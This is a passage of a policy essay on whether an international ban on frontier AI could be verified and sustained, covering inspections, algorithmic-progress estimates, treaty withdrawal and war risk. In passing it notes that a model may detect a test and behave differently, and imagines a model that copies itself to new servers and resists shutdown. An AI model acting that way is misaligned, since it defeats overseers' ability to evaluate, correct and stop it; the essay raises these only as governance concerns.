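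Among innovations that needed more than trivial computation, the total used has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will involve about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which inspectors would have a better chance of noticing. But the trend comes from laboratories with plenty of chips, so it shows how much researchers use when they can and is a weaker guide to what a fugitive group would need.

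Small experiments can also be misleading. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, and a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues that found the benefit of several major innovations depends on the scale of training. A hidden group with eight chips could collect promising ideas for years without knowing which ones would work on large models. Testing them would require a larger cluster, which would be easier to discover, so a ban would do more to stop people from confirming ideas than from coming up with them.

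A state could break the ban in a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies eight proposals for international agreements and splits enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. It concludes that the search for hidden chips would break down first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. The eight proposals concentrate on chips that inspectors already know about.

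### How many people inspectors would need to follow

Few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors listed by the developers of six models, including GPT-5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. After allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimated that the leading companies employ around 5,000 research staff. The number of people critical to progress is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, who then ran an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to build a frontier model.

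Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main chip companies employee about a million, and several million to tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier research, with thousands at the low end. Governments could interview that many people and track where they work. The MIRI draft proposes both, and would allow a researcher's home state to oversee interviews by foreign officials.

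Governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, and Scher and colleagues suggest it as a model. Even at $1 million each, paying 5,000 AI researchers would cost $5 billion a year, about an eighth of the price of one large data centre. Keeping the list of researchers up to date would be harder. Over several decades the people on it would retire, and some of the millions with basic knowledge of AI could teach themselves the rest.

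Scher guesses informally that making frontier research illegal would reduce the total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would leave, and the work would carry a stigma. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban would be enforced.

If there were 10,000 researchers at the start, his guess would leave the equivalent of 100 to 1,000. If they were scattered, could not publish and had only a few chips each, they would probably achieve little. A government that gathered them in one secret institute would have a staff as large as Luan's 150, and possibly several times larger. Criminal penalties do little to prevent that, because the government that ordered the work would also control the prosecutors. The 1–10 percent figure is therefore encouraging about companies and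 academics but is weak evidence about Scher's first kind of violator.

### Foreign inspectors inside AI companies

Whole-Lab Inspection, the plan to put American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, is the most thorough check anyone has proposed for known companies. Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, set it out in AI Frontiers in August 2026. The inspectors could read messages and work logs, question employees, visit data centres, and examine code and records of how the company used its chips, but they could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already log their employees' screens and keystrokes, so a company would mainly have to give the inspectors access to existing records. AI agents could help search them.

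With that much access, inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules. They could check which jobs used the most computation and whether any of them was capabilities research. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision and prevent them from starting training runs. They could also see what kinds of skill a company was training into its models. For safety research, the two governments could approve particular subjects, such as resistance to manipulation by users or narrow medical work, and measure whether a model's general capability had risen afterwards. This seems more practical than a general test of effects.

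Choussat and Khoja respond to the objection about trade secrets by arguing that the secrets leak already, because employees change jobs, companies publish, and both states are good at espionage. That is probably true of many individual ideas, but a company that might lose some of its secrets to spies still has reason not to hand over all of them. Open access would also undermine another of Scher's mechanisms, keeping existing algorithms from spreading. Chinese and American inspectors would learn how the other country's best models worked, and their governments could use that knowledge if the agreement collapsed.

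Choussat and Khoja compare the plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The comparison supports their claim that rivals will admit inspectors to sensitive places. But inspectors of AI research would have to judge what a piece of code was for, not just count objects. To find undeclared laboratories, the plan relies on tracing chip sales and checking satellite images and electricity records.

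All this amounts to close surveillance of a few thousand employees at work. People in banks, nuclear plants and intelligence agencies accept similar surveillance as a condition of the job. Scher's list includes some stricter measures, such as secured offices where researchers could not bring their own phones, but these too would apply only to high-risk researchers and organisations.

### When AI systems do the research

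Most of these checks assume that people do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence by themselves. In June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement came into force.

A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any staff. Few employees could inform on it, and governments would have almost nobody to interview or follow from job to job, so the mechanisms they could introduce most easily would lose much of their value. AI systems are also easy to copy, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware.

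An inspector who reads everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than one who reads an employee's messages. Companies already use automated classifiers to detect requests about weapons, and they could easily extend these to AI research. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the classifiers covered every model on every chip. Because a model can run on few chips, Scher thinks this check would give high confidence only if inspectors had found virtually all the relevant clusters.

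Governments might instead try to prevent such models from being built. Scher suggests, as an example, limiting computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Neither rule is secure, because testers cannot yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and a model may detect a test and behave differently. The rules would also come too late for any capable model whose weights were already public. Supporters of a ban want it soon partly because each advance before it begins would make compliance harder to check.

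### Free speech and the growth of the rules

A ban that covers teaching and publishing restricts speech, even if inspectors never read private messages. Scher's list includes review before publication for research in the controlled class. Computer scientists now post much of their code and many of their results as they work, and they would have to stop doing so for controlled research.

American courts might not allow a ban on research. The draft relies on the "born secret" rule for nuclear information, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional. The Court might have ruled on it after 1979, when the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case as moot. A ban on AI research would be harder to defend in court, because the forbidden knowledge would be closer to ordinary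 software engineering than bomb design is.

Cryptography shows how broad such rules can become. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption methods as munitions under its export rules, and it has issued hundreds of secrecy orders on patent applications in the field. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for controlling research. They could also be a warning that such controls can restrict useful technology, since encryption now protects everyday payments and messages.

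The MIRI draft leaves room for similar growth. Its commentary mentions extending the restrictions to brain-inspired AI and to consumer hardware that trains models efficiently, and extending the monitoring to chip engineers. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could widen the restrictions immediately. As a safeguard, that change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. But narrowing the rules later could be difficult, because either superpower could veto it.

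Scher warns that governments could misuse his mechanisms for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or wider surveillance. He considers whistleblower programmes fairly harmless but says that some of the others would need extremely careful design. A law against dangerous research would give a regime that already jails its critics a new pretext for doing so, and the foreign inspectors would be looking for AI violations, not abuses of that law.

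### The police-state objection

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who studied algorithmic innovations) made the strongest case against lasting enforcement in a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He argues that a ban of more than a few decades would probably fail without a police state, though he does not accuse the ban's supporters of wanting one.

He begins with the falling cost of training. He infers from an estimate of the human brain's computation that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. (A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second reaches that total in about thirty years.) The MIRI draft, written two years later, caps training at the same number. If he is right, a permitted training run could one day produce the human-level AI that the ban is meant to prevent.

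Countries would also have an incentive to break the ban, because doing so could make them enormously rich. Matthew Barnett points out that governments have failed to abolish even tax havens, where the gains are much smaller. He concludes that a lasting ban would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. Finally, he argues that people can improve algorithms in small groups and share them as text, so stopping this work would mean policing what most countries treat as free speech. To illustrate this, he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a world where everyone must wear a collar of cameras and microphones while officials watch for forbidden activity. He adds that the damage might outlast the ban, citing East Germany, whose political culture still differs from that of the west decades after reunification.

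Nora Belrose, another critic of a pause, agrees that the institutions needed to enforce one worldwide would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She also expects a ban to push research underground and into countries with weaker safety rules.

One of several replies from supporters is *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It compares a ban to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which did not lead to totalitarianism. It also argues that a ban that began now would hardly affect the average person, because frontier AI still takes huge numbers of specialised chips. It concedes that a laptop might be enough in ten years if research on chips and algorithms continued, and says that governments should stop that research before it gets that far.

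Scher and colleagues expect that without a ban, a private company will build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave between one and ten people in control of it. They consider that a greater threat to freedom than inspections. This only answers critics who think that superintelligence is near and that somebody could control it. Critics who expect AI's benefits to spread widely don't foresee this concentration of power, so avoiding it gives them no reason to accept inspections.

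One commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay raised a different doubt. The commenter thought people and states would almost certainly end a pause before they accepted totalitarianism, so if enforcement failed, the ban would probably lapse. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, so nobody should treat the danger as remote. His figure shows that many governments would be willing to use such methods at home, but not that the United States and other democracies, which a global police state would also need, would adopt them for the sake of an AI treaty.

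Both sides accept that monitoring would become intolerable if anyone could build dangerous AI on an ordinary computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be morally undesirable to try. The two sides disagree about whether a ban can prevent that situation. Supporters say it can, because it would stop the research that lets AI be trained with less computing power. But the ban on that research is also the hardest part of the agreement for inspectors to check, since much of the work needs only a few chips. If Scher is right that research effort would fall by at least 90 percent, and if small secret groups cannot tell which of their ideas work at scale, inspectors could keep watching only data centres and specialists for a long time. If AI systems can do the research on hardware that anyone is allowed to own, Matthew Barnett's argument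 applies much sooner than the few decades he had in mind.

The chance of catastrophe also affects how much intrusion a person will accept. Matthew Barnett writes that he would prefer a global police state to a global AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. In 2023, he did not think the evidence came close to showing that one was imminent, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on ordinary morality about as well as an adult.

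## How long could the ban last as AI methods and chips improve?

A cap on training runs would weaken even if everybody obeyed it, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They estimate that developers would gain about 0.3 points a year without using more computation. At that rate, models trained at the cap would go from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's in about three and a half years. The full range of the estimate is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so this could take anywhere from about two to ten years.

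A simple formula gives the life of a fixed threshold. Let G be the computation a dangerous model would need today, divided by the computation the threshold allows. Let g be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so that g = 3 means a given capability needs a third as much computation each year. After t years the dangerous model needs only 1/gᵗ of the original amount. It fits under the threshold once gᵗ equals G, so

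t = ln(G) / ln(g)

The MIRI draft sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated, as of September 2025, that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If Grok 4 stands in for a dangerous model, G is 500. If g is 3, the threshold lasts ln 500 / ln 3, or about 5.7 years.

Grok 4 is only an illustrative choice, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. How long the threshold lasts depends far more on g than on G. If the dangerous model needed ten times as much computation as Grok 4, the threshold would last only 2.1 years longer at g = 3. Published estimates of g differ by a factor of twenty or more.

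### How fast do methods improve?

The best-known estimate of g, the factor by which the computation needed for a given AI task falls each year, is about 3. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. *GATE* (2025), a paper on the economics of AI automation, gives a lower figure of roughly 2 for AI tasks in general, meaning that the computation they need halves each year.

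In a December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated a value of about 6. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained in different sizes with the same method. They used these families to measure how much extra computation improves capability, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to methods. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The first two imply values of 5 and 4. Llama 3.1 implies 20 because extra computation seems to have helped it less, which leaves more of the improvement attributed to methods. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it, so their range runs from 1 to 50.

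MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a rate of 16× to 60× per year for 2023 to 2025. This estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. It also measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Critics replied that newer models are tuned more closely to the benchmarks, and that many use extra computation when they answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it was. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the benchmark paper, disputes MIRI's method but agrees that 3× per year is too low for catch-up progress.

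A catch-up rate suits the Grok 4 example because Grok 4 exists and others can learn from it. It is less suitable for a dangerous model that nobody has built yet, since developers would have no existing model to learn from.

The table applies the formula to these estimates. Its last column replaces the legal threshold with the most computation that sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could do in a year. At 40 percent of full speed, they could do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so G rises to 2,500.

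| Yearly gain (g) | Basis | Years until Grok 4's capability fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Hypothetical slowdown under a ban | 24 | 30 |
| 2 | *GATE*, AI tasks in general | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 2024 study, pre-training only | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 60 | MIRI, top of the range | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The values in the last two columns are close together. At g = 3, hardware that nobody inspects could achieve a capability about a year and a half after that capability first comes under the legal cap.

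Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which yearly averages don't show. As Scher and colleagues point out, Ho's 2024 study estimates that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size at the start of a ban would shorten the 5.7 years to 3.9, perhaps with little warning.

It is also somewhat unclear what these studies measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The MIRI draft includes data selection and generation among the methods it could restrict. But inspectors might find it harder to object to a company cleaning up its text collection, because that doesn't look much like forbidden research.

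### Would progress slow once money and talent left?

All these estimates come from years when companies were pouring money into AI. Nobody has measured g under a ban.

Matthew Barnett, the critic who expects a lasting ban to need a police state, thinks progress would continue despite a ban. He estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP could eventually be enough to train human-level AI. To support this, he notes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't require a data centre. He sees no reason why the cost should stop falling there, because evolution did not select for brains that are cheap to produce in an industrial economy.

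He also notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware 1,000 percent more expensive, an elevenfold rise, three and a half halvings would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Algorithms have improved even faster. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision halved every nine months.

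The brain is better evidence of how low costs might eventually fall than of how soon. Counting only a lifetime of brain activity also leaves out the evolution that produced the brain's design, which engineers would have to replace with research. The price trend depends on chip makers continuing to improve their products, which the MIRI draft would forbid.

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to develop, replied that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically as capital and talent moved to other industries. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation breaks up such a cluster, it usually does not re-form abroad. Countries that flout international rules seldom attract innovators. He concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that anyone can copy a finished system.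 Most of his historical cases lasted about fifty years, so they offer little guidance on a ban that lasts for centuries.

Some evidence on computing supports Heninger. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. Researchers needed a lot of computation to develop and validate them. If that remains true, a cap on training also lowers g. Small groups could still find lesser improvements that add up, but would be less likely to make an advance as large as the transformer.

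Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress fell in proportion, every number in the table would be ten times larger. Progress would probably fall by less, because researchers duplicate one another's work and those who remained could pick the most promising ideas. If a tenth of the effort produced a quarter of the progress, counted in halvings per year, g would drop from 3 to about 1.3 and the threshold would last more than twenty years. The one-quarter figure is an untested assumption, chosen to show the scale of the effect.

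AI systems could push g the other way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, and concludes that if the loop is possible, limits on hardware would not prevent very rapid gains. If a ban left existing models running, they would still be available to do this research, unless inspectors could stop people from using them for it. The Chicago result is a reason to doubt Forethought's conclusion, since automated researchers would also need large experiments to validate their best ideas.

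### What the remedies cost

States could lower the training threshold as methods improve. If g = 3, they would have to divide the threshold by three every year to keep the original margin. After about four years the prohibition would start at 10²² FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft now requires no permission. After ten years the limit would be 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than the 2017 experiments behind the transformer used. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about 45 minutes.

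A limit that low would restrict much ordinary science. The technical body could exempt medical models, self-driving cars and other safe uses, but it would then have to judge thousands of small projects, including many it could not practically detect. At g = 1.3, the threshold would have to fall only to about 7 × 10²² over the same ten years, and most small users would not notice.

Inspectors would also have to look for smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024. Scher and colleagues estimate that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, sites with 1,000 may or may not be, and sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They chose the limit of sixteen partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible to enforce,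 though they allow that it might have to drop to eight. If the limit shrank threefold each year, it would fall from sixteen chips to one in two and a half years.

Distributed training would add to the problem by letting people combine many small clusters. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, lists some ways states could respond, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. It concedes that competent adversaries might evade detection by the providers. Such monitoring would also move enforcement from data centres onto the public internet.

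Faster chips do not weaken a threshold counted in FLOP, and a limit counted in H100-equivalents already allows for them, but they would let more people afford the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the capacity of sixteen H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $36,000 after ten years. More efficient chips also use less electricity, so a secret data centre would be easier to hide.

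The MIRI draft would therefore stop research on better AI chips and on ways of making them. Its Executive Council could also cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest expansion. Everyone who uses AI would lose out, because better hardware would no longer make inference cheaper. The restrictions could also hold back phones and ordinary computers, which rely on some of the same manufacturing processes. The hardwired pause would avoid some of this harm by letting inference chips improve while chips capable of training disappeared.

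Lowering g would extend the ban more than any of these measures. Making the threshold ten times stricter adds about two years at g = 3, while cutting g from 3 to 1.3 adds about eighteen. How long the ban lasts therefore depends mostly on its restrictions on research, the part inspectors would find hardest to check.

### Models that nobody can recall

A violator could start from models that developers released before the ban, but the formula assumes that a violator starts from nothing. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and people all over the world have copies. The drafters accept that no agreement could stop people from using these models.

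The draft would instead limit how much people can improve older models, by setting a stricter cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training. Sixteen H100s could reach that cap in about six months, so someone with a lawful, unmonitored cluster could easily exceed it. The further training would also build on all the computation that went into the original model. If researchers discovered a much better post-training method, they could apply it to every powerful model already in circulation, and the time left could be much shorter than the table suggests.

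*The Closing Window* describes verifying that a model has been deleted as an unsolved problem, so keeping a model private is of limited help. During training, a developer normally spreads many copies of a model across its chips and saves intermediate versions. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. A government that had erased every copy could not prove it to a rival, and the rival would have reason to keep its own copies.

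Peter Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, could do much of the research toward a model that could, or could be modified to do either. A model could therefore meet the definition even if its immediate abilities looked harmless. In June 2026 he judged that existing systems did not meet it, but someone would have to reassess this for each new release.

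If a model of that kind could also copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, governments would have few good options. Barnett cites a RAND report that covers measures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

### How governments could lose the option of a ban

*The Closing Window* asks whether governments that don't want a ban today could still impose one later. It identifies fifteen developments that would make this harder and rates how easily governments could undo each. It rates four as reversible, three of which are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and weak deterrence. The five that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse all concern knowledge or software: continued algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI that need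 far less computation, the creation of a dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of one that can operate by itself.

The remaining six would be hard to undo. They include the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI, which would make any halt more expensive.

Barnett finds no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. He therefore wants governments to act early with measures that fall well short of a halt. Governments would require new chips to report their location in order to work, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and make AI companies report their systems' abilities and any incidents. He also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing capacity from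 large cloud companies. This would make chips easier to track but leave universities and start-ups more dependent on a few big firms.

Most of these measures would be useful for either licensing or a ban, so a government could adopt them without deciding between the two. But none of them slows algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research, but he does not propose any before the halt begins. Until the halt, methods would keep improving at the present rate, and each year of waiting would shorten the time any given threshold lasts by about a year.

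## Would states keep to the ban for decades?

The ban lasts only if the states able to build frontier AI keep choosing to comply. Each will weigh what it could gain by cheating against the risk that others catch it and stop it.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats undetected, and loses L if others catch it and stop it in time. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. The state does better by complying when that figure is below zero, which means

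p > G / (G + L)

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from getting caught, the chance of getting caught has to exceed 50 percent to deter it. If it would gain nine times as much as it would lose, the chance has to exceed 90 percent, which is a hard standard for inspectors who may be unable to find small clusters of chips.

G depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. Let q be the chance that a state could control the system it built, W the value of succeeding, and D the harm if it lost control. Then G = qW − (1 − q)D. The table assumes W is nine times L.

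| Leaders' estimate of q | Detection needed if D equals W | Detection needed if D is ten times W |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 75% | 82% | None |
| 60% | 64% | None |
| 50% | None | None |

"None" means that cheating is not worth the risk even with no chance of detection. Yudkowsky and Soares think any government that understood the danger would be in that position. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that nobody is close to controlling a superintelligence, so building one would be suicide. They concede that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power, and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, might take the gamble. In the table, that leader complies only if detection is 80 to 89 percent likely. The leaders most tempted to cheat would also be the most optimistic, so the average opinion of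 experts or governments is a poor guide to who will break the agreement.

The model is too simple in several ways. It treats detecting a secret project and stopping it as a single event. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding a project, and other states then have a 90 percent chance of stopping it in time, the combined chance is about 86 percent, which falls short of 90. Longer projects can be easier to detect, though. A project that takes five years and has a 30 percent risk of exposure each year has an 83 percent chance of being discovered.

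The model also leaves out the fear that the other side will cheat. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has to compare cheating with coming second in a race, rather than with a stable ban. Muhammad Amir, who studies strategic competition at Deakin University, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that a freeze fails as soon as one party suspects another of cheating. He prefers rules that benefit a state whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force. His objection is strong if leaders see superintelligence as a weapon, but weaker if they think nobody could control it, because coming first would then be no better than coming second.

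### How small yearly risks add up

If the ban has the same chance r of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 8% |

For the ban to have a 90 percent chance of lasting thirty years, its risk of collapse could be no higher than about 0.35 percent a year. If an American exit, a Chinese exit and a successful secret project each had a 1 percent chance every year, the combined risk would be about 3 percent a year, and the ban would more likely than not collapse within thirty years.

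Arms control offers some rough comparisons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles for an unlimited time. As Scher and colleagues note, the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970, has done better. Only one member, North Korea, has left in 56 years. That rate, about 1.8 percent a year, implies a 42 percent chance of at least one departure in any thirty years, though an estimate based on one case is very uncertain. The nuclear treaty stayed in force after North Korea left, but an AI ban would have to be much stricter. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once.

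The yearly risk would change over time. It might fall as inspectors gained experience and governments came to trust them, or rise as better methods made cheating easier. A ban that collapsed early could still be useful. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year ban might reduce the danger substantially compared with the present race.

### Tax havens and the superpower coalition

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, by Matthew Barnett, compares countries that break an AI ban to tax havens. Governments would collect more tax if every country kept its rates up, but any country that cuts them attracts capital. The strength of the comparison depends on how much a country gains by breaking ranks. With AI, Barnett thinks, such a country might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined.

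The comparison with tax havens is less damaging than it first appears. Everybody knows where the havens are, so p is close to 100 percent, and they survive because L is close to zero. A haven also needs only to pass a law, while a state that wanted to build frontier AI would need chips that a few countries control. Barnett's argument about the size of the prize is stronger. If G is 99 times L, the chance of getting caught and stopped has to exceed 99 percent, and punishment can raise L only so far. If a government believed the prize was that large, other states would have to make success physically impossible.

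Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could do this to almost any other country. They expect the two to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. This is plausible for a middle-sized country that buys its chips from one superpower and trades heavily with the other. But no third party could coerce the United States or China. Each would have to restrain itself or fear the other, so the ban depends mainly on how their leaders see G.

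### The terms for enforcement and withdrawal

Under the MIRI draft, any member could raise a concern about another, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

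The council could also amend the agreement without a vote of the other members, who could only propose changes and attend the review conferences. This would protect the ban from being weakened, since both superpowers would have to agree to loosen it. It would also bind other states to terms they had never accepted, and their main remedy would be to leave the agreement.

The agreement would have no end date and would be hard to leave. A member could withdraw only if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, and it would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. After it left, the remaining members could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was working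 toward superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues found little precedent for such terms and admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. A superpower that had decided to resume AI development would be very unlikely to surrender its chips first. They mention some stronger options, including kill-switches that would let American and Chinese officials shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. Either would make a sudden exit harder, but it would also let each superpower cut off the other's AI services during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan. That gives both a good reason to refuse.

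### The risk of war

The draft allows what it calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member could take them on credible evidence that somebody, inside or outside the agreement, was building superintelligence or about to start. Except in emergencies, they are meant as a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member would have to name its targets and say what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or change a regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each attack, but the attacker would not need its permission.

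Similar threats are usually implicit in arms control. Scher and colleagues made theirs explicit because they think clear warnings deter better. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement could lead to war if the offending country chose to escalate, but think saving humanity justifies the risk.

Most of the precedents concern Iran and Iraq. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010 to destroy Iranian centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998 a bombing campaign hit Iraqi weapons facilities after Iraq obstructed inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq could respond with nuclear weapons, but China could if the United States struck a secret Chinese data centre. A clause requiring China not to regard the strike as provocation would give little reassurance. If Chinese leaders expected the United States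 to hold back, L would be small for them, but a misjudgement could lead to nuclear war.

States can also attack because of a mistaken suspicion. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that inspectors could not find afterwards. Suspicions about AI could be harder to settle, because the same chips in the same building can be used for permitted or forbidden work.

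Supporters reply that an unrestricted race could also cause wars. Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI might undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt countries to strike first. It is fair to compare the risk of war under a ban with the risk without one, though nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

Other states are more likely to stop a cheat without a war if they have plenty of time. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers used this idea. Its negotiators wanted to extend Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and to run about 5,000 centrifuges. With less material to start from and fewer machines, Iran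 would need longer to make enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have time to notice.

The limits on Iran's nuclear program worked while they were in force. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In early 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

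For an AI ban, the condition would be that breakout time exceeds the total time other states need to detect a violation and respond. Breakout time depends heavily on how many chips a state has. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies that 100,000 H100s could repeat its training run in about five months. A superpower that had kept a million of them could do it in two weeks. If it expelled the inspectors, its rival would know at once, but could do little in two weeks short of an attack.

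A proposal from September 2026 would apply the Iranian method to AI. It would set the limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. The margin is wide because planners might estimate a breakout time of three years when it is really one. If a new training method leaked, the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone could hold, or ban the strongest models.

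A target of that length could require states to give up existing AI capabilities. If today's best models are only a year or two away from AI that can improve itself without human help, freezing development now would leave too little time. Under the proposal, states might therefore have to destroy the weights of models such as GPT-6, though no state could prove it had done so.

Breakout time is also harder to measure for AI. Physicists can calculate how quickly a known number of centrifuges will enrich a known amount of uranium, but nobody knows how much computation it would take to get from an existing model to a dangerous one, and existing models help with the research. The Iran deal's principle of setting limits by how long a violation would take is still useful, but the deal's one-year figure can't simply be applied to AI.

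### Two broken commitments

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositaries. The convention, which banned members from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, came into force in March 1975. By then Soviet officials had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became the centre of the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff.

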